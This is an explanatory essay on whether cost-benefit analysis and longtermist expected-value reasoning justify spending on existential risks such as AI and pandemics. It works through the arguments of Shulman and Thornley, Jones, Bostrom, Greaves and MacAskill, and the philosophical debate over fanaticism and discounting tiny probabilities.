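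One of Ord's objections was that a package can pass the test while parts of it fail. Suppose the better half, costing $200 billion, produced $500 billion of the benefits. The other half would produce only $146 billion for the same price, and a careful analyst would drop it. Since the package as a whole only just passes on the cautious figures, Ord expected the US government to fund something notably more modest. He added that analysts usually disapprove of basing such a large spending decision on guesswork.

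Thornley replied that the figures were cautious at every step, and that with more reasonable ones each item would plausibly pass on its own. He then wrote a new passage for the chapter with more favourable ratios. He also pointed out that a speculative estimate, if it is unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high, but it is hard to tell whether an estimate is unbiased when nobody can check it against results.

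Ord also objected that the argument fails in most countries. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and Ord thought its government valued a statistical life at about a fifth of the US figure. The same package would therefore look about 25 times worse to the British Treasury. Even the most favourable US ratio, a little over 20, falls below 1 when divided by 25.

The package would save as many lives worldwide if Britain paid for it, but British analysts would count only the British ones. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, which could make even a $1 trillion programme worthwhile for all of them. Ord objected that such agreements are very hard to reach even when every country would benefit, and that the case for relying on cost-benefit analysis is weaker if it depends on them. Thornley agreed, but took some hope from the Montreal Protocol,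 the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Analysts had found that America would benefit from acting alone and would gain even more if other countries joined.

### Jones's model of a purely selfish spender

The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger budgets for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head.

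His model has one representative person, who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on making AI safer. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's own life, and β discounts V because it comes later. It pays to keep spending until one more dollar of safety adds less to the second term than it takes from the first. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

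s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (size of the risk) × (value of life).

Here effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life. Multiplied together, these give 1.8%.

In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even if the person in the model cares nothing for future generations, the optimal choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

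| Assumption changed from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

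Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to bring optimal spending to zero. A selfish spender stands to lose only the rest of one lifetime, so the benefit is never large enough to make up for a tiny probability.

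The large spending recommendations are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. In the baseline case, spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million a life. But the recommended 15.8% of GDP comes to more than $13,000 per person a year, or over $130,000 across the decade. The March 2025 paper seems to mix its units, since it measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of reduced consumption as one.

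Spreading the simple estimate of 1.8% over ten years gives about 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States, which is close to the $40 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's package. The fuller model's estimate falls further, because its baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction would be worth $25,000 to each person but would cost about $85,000 per person. At that rate, even the first and most effective dollars would cost more than the benefit they bring.

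Spending on AI safety can still be worthwhile if the first projects work much better than Jones's baseline assumes, as Shulman and Thornley think they would. At the baseline's effectiveness, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. The two analyses value American lives in much the same way, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it would reduce the risk.

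In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He also made the weaker claim that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim still holds after the correction if early spending is reasonably effective, since Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at under $100 million a year.

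In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari noted that during the pandemic both the deaths and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow it down, so their real cost may be the delay in AI's benefits, which a safety budget does not include. He also asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Cost-benefit analysis treats it that way, and longtermists think this leaves out most of the loss.

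### Whether longtermism asks too much of voters

Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave that further loss out of their calculations unless citizens are willing to pay to prevent it. They argue that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots" because it supports extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, as well as more spending to prevent catastrophes.

Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of 100 trillion future lives, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million of those lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, without discounting, that would be worth $700 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year.

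A government that reasoned this way could pay scientists large salaries to avoid slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

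They also think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against existential risk already pass it and further measures would add less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of a pathogen spreading lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a monitoring network has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, the same research lowers the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

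Governments could go somewhat further where voters want them to. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to try to persuade the public to pay more, but to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than the public is willing to pay. They warn that people may otherwise fear what longtermists would do with power and exclude them.

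Ord denied that longtermism demands too much sacrifice. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on the sacrifices a government may impose, just as someone can value foreigners' lives equally without wanting to give away the whole national budget. Other people think extinction is especially bad for reasons that don't depend on adding up future lives, such as loyalty to a chain of generations that goes back thousands of years. Ord proposed that the world spend more on protecting its future than it does on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of its income.

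Ord also disliked the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He accepted that voters would reject extreme policies and that imposing them might be wrong. But elected leaders can appeal to moral ideals that the public does not yet share, as some did in ending slavery, and he saw nothing undemocratic in doing so on behalf of future people.

Thornley agreed that such advocacy is legitimate and that some longtermist arguments don't go too far, but he still objected that those arguments give a government no way to decide where to stop. A government can use cost-benefit analysis, but not loyalty to past generations, to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. This is an advantage for an official who has to set a budget, but the precision is partly illusory when the amount of risk the money removes is a guess.

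Shulman and Thornley also do not quantify how much safety longtermists would give up. Ord expected the loss to be larger than they suggest, because he thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund less than they think it would.

### A harder test for donors

A measure can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a donor's money. The US government will pay millions of dollars to save an American, but a donor can save people in poor countries for far less. *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost of saving a life through its four top programmes at $3,500 to $5,500. These programmes provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for childhood vaccination.

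Shulman and Thornley's package looks expensive beside these. Cutting the risk of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, counting everyone in the world. The package costs $400 billion, or $80,000 per life saved. Their more optimistic estimate of a 0.5-point cut lowers this to $16,000, still about three times the cost per life of GiveWell's most expensive programme. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the package would have to cut the risk by 1.6 points, nearly all of the 1.85% risk they estimate.

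The best projects might save lives at a far lower cost than the package as a whole. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, made rough estimates for particular risks, counting only people alive today. For AI, he used an earlier estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%, and assumed that the spending would last 30 years. If the risk starts at Ord's 10%, that $3 billion would cut it by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, this would save an expected 8 million lives at $375 each, far less than the $4,500 per life he used for mosquito nets.

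Lifland's figure for engineered pandemics shows how sensitive such estimates are to assumptions. One published estimate implied a cost of about $104,000 per life. He used $1,000 instead, because the published estimate was described as conservative and the same precautions would also prevent smaller outbreaks. An adjustment that large can determine whether the work is more cost-effective than mosquito nets. He concluded that existential risk work and the best global health work are about equally cost-effective if future people don't count.

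Readers of his essay suggested that even rough equality might be too generous to existential risk work. Many people alive now will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, so preventing it would save fewer of them than the estimates assume. Donors also fund the cheapest ways of reducing risk first, and one reader guessed that later donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. Trials and monitoring support GiveWell's programmes, and a donor willing to accept weaker evidence might find global health programmes with higher expected returns too.

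A government may still have good reason to protect its citizens, since it would not otherwise send the whole $400 billion to malaria programmes. But the size-of-risk argument is weaker for a donor who is free to help anyone in the world. Concern for future people could make the package competitive with malaria programmes for that donor, without relying on astronomical numbers. If every catastrophe that the package prevented would have been existential, then even at $80,000 per life, the donor would only have to value all future generations at about 20 times the lives lost in the catastrophe.

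## The view that small probabilities of vast value justify the work

Defenders of the small-probability argument count each future life equally with a present one, so they would value future generations more than 20 times as highly as the people a catastrophe would kill. On their view, a reduction in risk too small to measure could do more good than the best health charity.

### Bostrom's hundred million lives

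Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains the best-known version of the calculation. It builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes, namely peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

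Bostrom estimates how much the second war would destroy. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Cutting existential risk by that amount is therefore worth

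10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. At roughly $5,000 per life, a donor to GiveWell's top charities would have to spend $500 billion to save as many people.

This is his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. He takes the largest figure from *Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 paper on the cost of delaying space settlement.

| Who lives in the future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years | Value of cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ |
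|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people at a time, on Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives |
| Human minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives |

Even if the last figure has only a 1% chance of being right, it adds 10⁵⁰ lives to the expected total. Bostrom multiplies this by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The answer should be 10³⁰ lives, but he gives it as a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10²⁰. This error of a factor of ten billion doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than the present population of the world. That makes the argument very robust, but it also illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that evidence hardly affects arguments of this kind.

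Bostrom says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that the effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. From this he derives Maxipok, the rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

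A cut of 10⁻⁸ may be less modest than it sounds. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that the calculation concerns the total risk over the whole billion years, so surviving one dangerous century is not enough. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. The calculation is therefore much more convincing if the risk will eventually fall to a very low level.

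### What $100 could buy

Greaves and MacAskill compare benefits to the far future with the most good that money can do in the present. Their essay on strong longtermism was a working paper in 2021 and became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves co-edited. In the 2021 version, they make two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money and which career or charity a person chooses. The first is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning everything more than about a century away. The second is that the benefits of those options fall mostly in the far future.

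Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then have to show that $100 can do more for people who will live long after the donor is dead. Most actions seem unlikely to do this, because their effects become impossible to predict and seem to wash out over time. The exceptions are actions that help decide which of several very long-lasting states the world settles into. Extinction is one such state, because humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. A world controlled by a superintelligent AI could be another, since the AI could copy itself, would never age, and could pursue the same goals for as long as civilisation lasted.

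The estimates for particular projects depend on how many beings the future will contain. The main estimate is an expected 10²⁴ future beings. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), assumes that life stays on Earth and that there are no digital minds.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
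|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's search for large asteroids, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems, to prevent pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together these give the 1 in 100,000 chance that the spending prevents a catastrophe. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so its chance is 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, that $100 saves an expected 100 lives, and if 10²⁴ are at stake, it saves an expected trillion.

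If there will be 10¹⁸ future beings, every project in the table does better than mosquito nets. If there will be 10¹⁴, only AI work and the asteroid search that NASA has already done do better. A donor who gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds therefore has to rely on the AI estimate, for which Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence. But AI work would still match mosquito nets if the estimate were 4,000 times too high and $1 billion had only a 1 in 400 million chance of averting a catastrophe.

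They concede that the case would fail for someone who expected only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk from AI at 0.001%, and thought $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. On those figures, $100 would save an expected 0.001 lives. They call this combination of estimates unreasonable but admit that this is contentious.

The argument so far concerns which options are best, but many people deny that anyone has to do whatever is best. They think a parent may save their own child instead of several strangers, for example. Greaves and MacAskill reply that smaller permissions of this kind no longer hold when enough is at stake, as in wartime, when people can have a duty to give up luxuries and accept danger. A donor who has already decided to give money away sacrifices little by choosing one charity over another, so they ought to choose one close to the best. Some critics object that a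 tiny expected benefit to each of a vast number of people cannot create a duty. But a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to each other person, and might still have had a duty to fight.

### Whether strong longtermism needs tiny probabilities

The tiny probability in this argument can be the chance that the future is vast or the chance that the work succeeds. Greaves and MacAskill include the restricted estimate partly to address the first, because they sympathise with people who do not want the whole case to depend on a few highly speculative scenarios.

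To illustrate the second, they describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Saving the thousand seems at least permissible, which suggests that expected value may be a poor guide when probabilities are extremely small.

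Greaves and MacAskill compare a society's chances of preventing a catastrophe with everyday risks to show that they are large enough to act on. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is ten times the cyclist's entire risk. A single $10,000 donation has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing one, and they find no everyday precaution that matches it. The closest is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts on short trips for that reason.

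It seems sensible, then, for a society to spend the money, but odd for any one person to contribute on such a slim chance. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust the first of these conflicting intuitions, because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. They also think that rejecting fanaticism might have unacceptable consequences, but they hold this view tentatively because research on theories of choice that avoid fanaticism was still at an early stage.

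### The stepwise argument for fanaticism

The argument that rejecting fanaticism has unacceptable implications owes much to Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), published in *Ethics* in 2022. The paper opens with a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One is a malaria charity that would certainly use the money to prevent one death. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The donation has a minute chance of making this research succeed, which would allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same would be true if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

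Wilkinson admits to finding this verdict counterintuitive and says that fanaticism has few defenders. The notable ones are Pascal, Parfit and Alan Hájek, who mostly accept it because expected value theory requires it. That reason won't persuade anyone who doubts expected value theory, so Wilkinson looks for arguments that don't rely on it.

The first argument, which originated with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. It starts with saving one stranger for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion people seems better, since the risk of failure is only one in a million and the gain is huge. A 0.999999² chance of saving 10 to the power of ten billion people seems better still. Each further step multiplies the probability by 0.999999 and raises the payoff enough to make the trade attractive. After about 28 million steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion,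 and after about 230 million it is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving the stranger for certain.

The argument needs only two premises.

1. There is some fixed fraction, slightly less than 1, by which it is always worth reducing the probability of a good in return for a large enough increase in its size.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers call this transitivity.

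Neither premise limits how much larger the payoff has to be, so a very cautious person could demand an enormous increase at every step and still end up with fanaticism. But the probability has to fall by the same fraction each time. If people accepted only smaller and smaller proportional reductions as the probability fell, the sequence could go on forever without dropping below, say, one in a thousand.

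A reader who finds the conclusion absurd can reject the first premise, and Wilkinson concedes that this may be less counterintuitive than accepting fanaticism. Rejecting it implies that below some probability, perhaps a vague one, no payoff is large enough to justify the gamble. One way to get this result is to cap how much any outcome can count.

Wilkinson also questions the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1% risk as zero are not good judges of what to do about a chance of one in a trillion. But the stepwise argument also relies on intuitions about probability, and people may be wrong about those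 too, including the judgement that a fall in probability of one part in a million is always worth accepting for a large enough gain.

### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use the same kind of sequence to show that every response to it is unpleasant. In their story, God offers a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil next offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time.

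| Trades | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so someone who wants to maximize expected years never stops trading. After 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 10,000, the chance that it works is about 4.5 in 100,000, so the person has given up a guaranteed year and will almost certainly die that night. The devil in the original story makes 50,000 trades, which leaves a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹.

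Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three features.

- **Recklessness**: for any sure good, however great, and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite good that is better to have at that probability. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity**: in some cases, no increase in the size of a good, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
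- **Non-transitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, the devil can always make the next trade attractive, though he may have to offer a hundred or a million times as many years rather than ten times as many. A finite number of slight reductions can bring the probability from certainty down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which proves that the theory is reckless.

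Giving up transitivity would let the dying person approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But someone with those preferences would swap the last ticket for the first and then start trading with the devil again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, and they concentrate on the other two possibilities.

Timidity conflicts with some judgements that seem much safer than any view about long shots. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that no machine with only a 9.9% chance of saving anyone would be better, however many people it could save. Now suppose the machine is improved in stages. The first new model saves 10,000 people, or 999 in the 1% of cases when it malfunctions. The second saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. Each model almost always saves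 ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst it saves one fewer, so each seems clearly better. The thousandth model saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Its chance of saving anyone is therefore 9.9%, so the timid theory implies that it is no better than the original machine.

The other general problem concerns events that nobody can influence. Suppose that, whatever we do, a certain number of people will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p. We can either add the same number of people here with a tiny probability q, or add a trillion times as many with probability p, where p is more than a trillion times q. The second option seems far better. Suppose also that its extra people would exist only if the distant people do, while the first option's would exist only if the distant people do not. Counting everyone, the first option raises the chance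 that anybody exists from p to p + q, and the second makes a population that already had probability p a trillion times larger. Beckstead and Thomas show that, in some case like this, a timid theory must deny that the second option is better, though the same theory might well prefer it without the distant galaxy. Wilkinson similarly argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let events in ancient Egypt, which they cannot affect, determine which of two options is better now.

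Philosophers still dispute these arguments. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examined the argument from distant events and a related argument of Wilkinson's. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) criticises a view that goes further than denying fanaticism, namely that one should never give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one. Tarsney argues that this view conflicts with three very plausible principles. The first is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is, the second forbids circles in which each option is better than the next, and the third is a weak version of the rule that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens.

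Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness about as implausible as timidity, so they do not endorse fanaticism. They show that reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles and rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above any guaranteed finite good, which brings back Pascal's wager. But recklessness is hard to avoid. Many philosophers think that people unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories by expected utility. On that approach, anyone who gives recklessness even a little credence has to act recklessly.

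### Who relies on the argument

No survey seems to have counted how many defenders of existential risk work rely on tiny probabilities. Judging by their published arguments, few use such probabilities to justify a particular project. Wilkinson and Tarsney defend claims about how to choose under uncertainty, and the research in Wilkinson's example is deliberately far-fetched. People who argue for spending on AI safety or pandemic prevention usually say that the risk is high, and some, like Yudkowsky, say they would abandon the work if its chance of success were tiny.

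Bostrom uses both arguments. He reports that people who have studied existential risk typically put it at 10% to 20% this century, then says that the enormous stakes may be the strongest reason for considering the risk significant. His example of reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point works best as an illustration of how little existential risk work would have to achieve to be worthwhile, rather than as a prediction of its effect. A critic who replies that the whole field depends on a one-in-100-million chance makes the mistake Yudkowsky described in the case of cryonics.

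Other longtermists do not want to defend the strong view. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named Ord and MacAskill as typical strong longtermists. After both men commented, the author added a note saying the post had turned out to attack a weak version of the opposing view. A longtermist who commented on another forum post, *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, also rejected strong longtermism and said a weaker form was much more widely held. But the strong view still has supporters. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a 2026 post, appeals to the scale of the future and says that no objection in the philosophical literature has won wide agreement.

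Even the standard case for longtermism is narrower than its largest numbers might lead readers to think. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that it focuses on a few risks and a few choices, and on the value of adding to current spending. It does not show that every decision should depend on the far future, or that a society should keep spending on existential risk once the best opportunities are gone.

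Tiny probabilities matter most to individual donors who want to rank existential risk work above everything else. On the restricted estimate, a $10,000 donation to AI safety saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with two or three if spent on mosquito nets, but the larger figure depends entirely on a 1 in 10 billion chance that the donation prevents a catastrophe. A donor who ignores chances that small needs another reason to give, such as the view that donors should consider the whole $1 billion programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe.

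## Objections to multiplying tiny probabilities by vast payoffs, and the replies

Some critics of the small-probability argument would change the rule of maximizing expected value by ignoring very small probabilities, capping the value of outcomes, or accepting options with less than the highest expected value. Others accept the rule but distrust the estimates of probability and value used to apply it. Each objection must also be tested against a 10% chance of catastrophe, because an objection that dismissed a risk that large would go too far.

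### Ignoring small probabilities

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating the least likely outcomes as if they could not happen, to solve a puzzle about gambling. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

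In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. He argues that people who maximise expected value will sometimes end up needlessly poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith defends a milder version, in which people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to.

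*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects some suggested thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the extra chance of dying within a day at 47 rather than at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a coin landing tails 50 times in a row, though he thinks other people can reasonably choose differently.

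The choice of threshold determines which small probabilities count. Under Monton's, Pascal keeps his wallet, since he gave the mugger only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, but a $10,000 donation to AI safety with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe still counts in full. Condorcet's threshold excludes both the donation and the everyday one-in-a-million risks in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*.

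It is also unclear what the threshold should apply to. A 10% risk of an AI catastrophe this century is far above all of these figures. But if the risk is spread evenly over the century, the chance that the catastrophe begins in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million, and the chance for any particular microsecond is below even Monton's threshold. Someone who ignored every improbable outcome could therefore ignore the whole 10% by describing it in enough detail. That would be absurd, but it is hard to find a non-arbitrary rule for how finely to divide the possibilities. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this dependence on how people divide up the possibilities cannot be avoided.

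In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek credits the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs with the complaint that people who ignore small probabilities will accept enormous risks for trivial rewards and pass up long shots worth taking. Ignored risks can also add up. Kosonen describes a case in which a million asteroids are approaching, each with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth, and a million crews can each deflect one at a small cost. If every crew ignores probabilities below a threshold slightly above one in a million, nobody acts, and the chance that at least one asteroid hits is about 63%.

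Pruss (2023) points out that a rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold can recommend accepting a tiny chance of a terrible deal. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a deal has a 25% chance of killing a thousand people and a 75% chance of saving one. Anyone would refuse it. Now suppose someone offers a two-in-a-million chance of being bound by the deal. The chance of the killings is 0.5 in a million, so the rule ignores it. The chance of saving one person is 1.5 in a million, which is above the threshold, so the rule recommends accepting.

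Kosonen considers a more careful version called tail discounting, which ranks a project's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change its place in the ranking, so the 10% risk cannot disappear. Even a very improbable extinction usually counts, because it ranks in the middle, between futures full of suffering and futures that go well. But tail discounting has a serious drawback, which Kosonen explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*: a clever trader could get someone who follows it to pay for something they could have kept for free.

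Tail discounting might well exclude space settlement and digital minds, which account for nearly all the expected lives in the largest estimates. Kosonen uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what money can do to calculate how many future people the argument needs without those two scenarios. The benchmark is $10,000 spent on mosquito nets, which saves about 2.5 lives.

| Use of $10,000 | Expected future people needed to match the nets | How long humanity must be expected to last |
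|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

These figures assume 11 billion people at a time, each living 80 years. For humanity to survive an expected 265 years, the annual risk of extinction only has to stay below 0.38%, which is about twice the annual rate implied by Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Kosonen concludes that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on humanity settling the galaxy. That case still depends on the estimate that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk.

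Discounting small probabilities weakens the case for existential risk work more when a donor applies it to the chance of making a difference. The donor faces three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever they do, it never happens, or their donation decides it. If the third has a probability of 1 in 10 billion and the discounting threshold is higher, the donor treats donating to AI safety as equivalent to doing nothing and gives to bed nets instead. Kosonen considers this the best argument from discounting against longtermism, and it applies equally if the baseline risk is 10%.

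But this version also goes wrong in some cases. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and humanity will last a billion years unless one of two space programmes extends its future. The first programme offers a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second offers a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. Kosonen sets up the case so that the first programme does at least as well as the second whatever happens, and sometimes better. But the rule ignores both programmes' chances of five billion years, because they fall below the threshold. That leaves scores of about 1.03 billion years for the first programme and 1.04 billion for the second, so the rule recommends the second, even though it is worse.

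Some philosophers would ignore far-fetched possibilities instead of improbable ones. Kaczmarek compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world and the mugger's magic does not. Kaczmarek thinks it is acceptable for people to ignore outcomes that depend on a theory they hardly believe. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly distinguishes the known odds of a fair roulette wheel from doubts about whether the wheel is fair.

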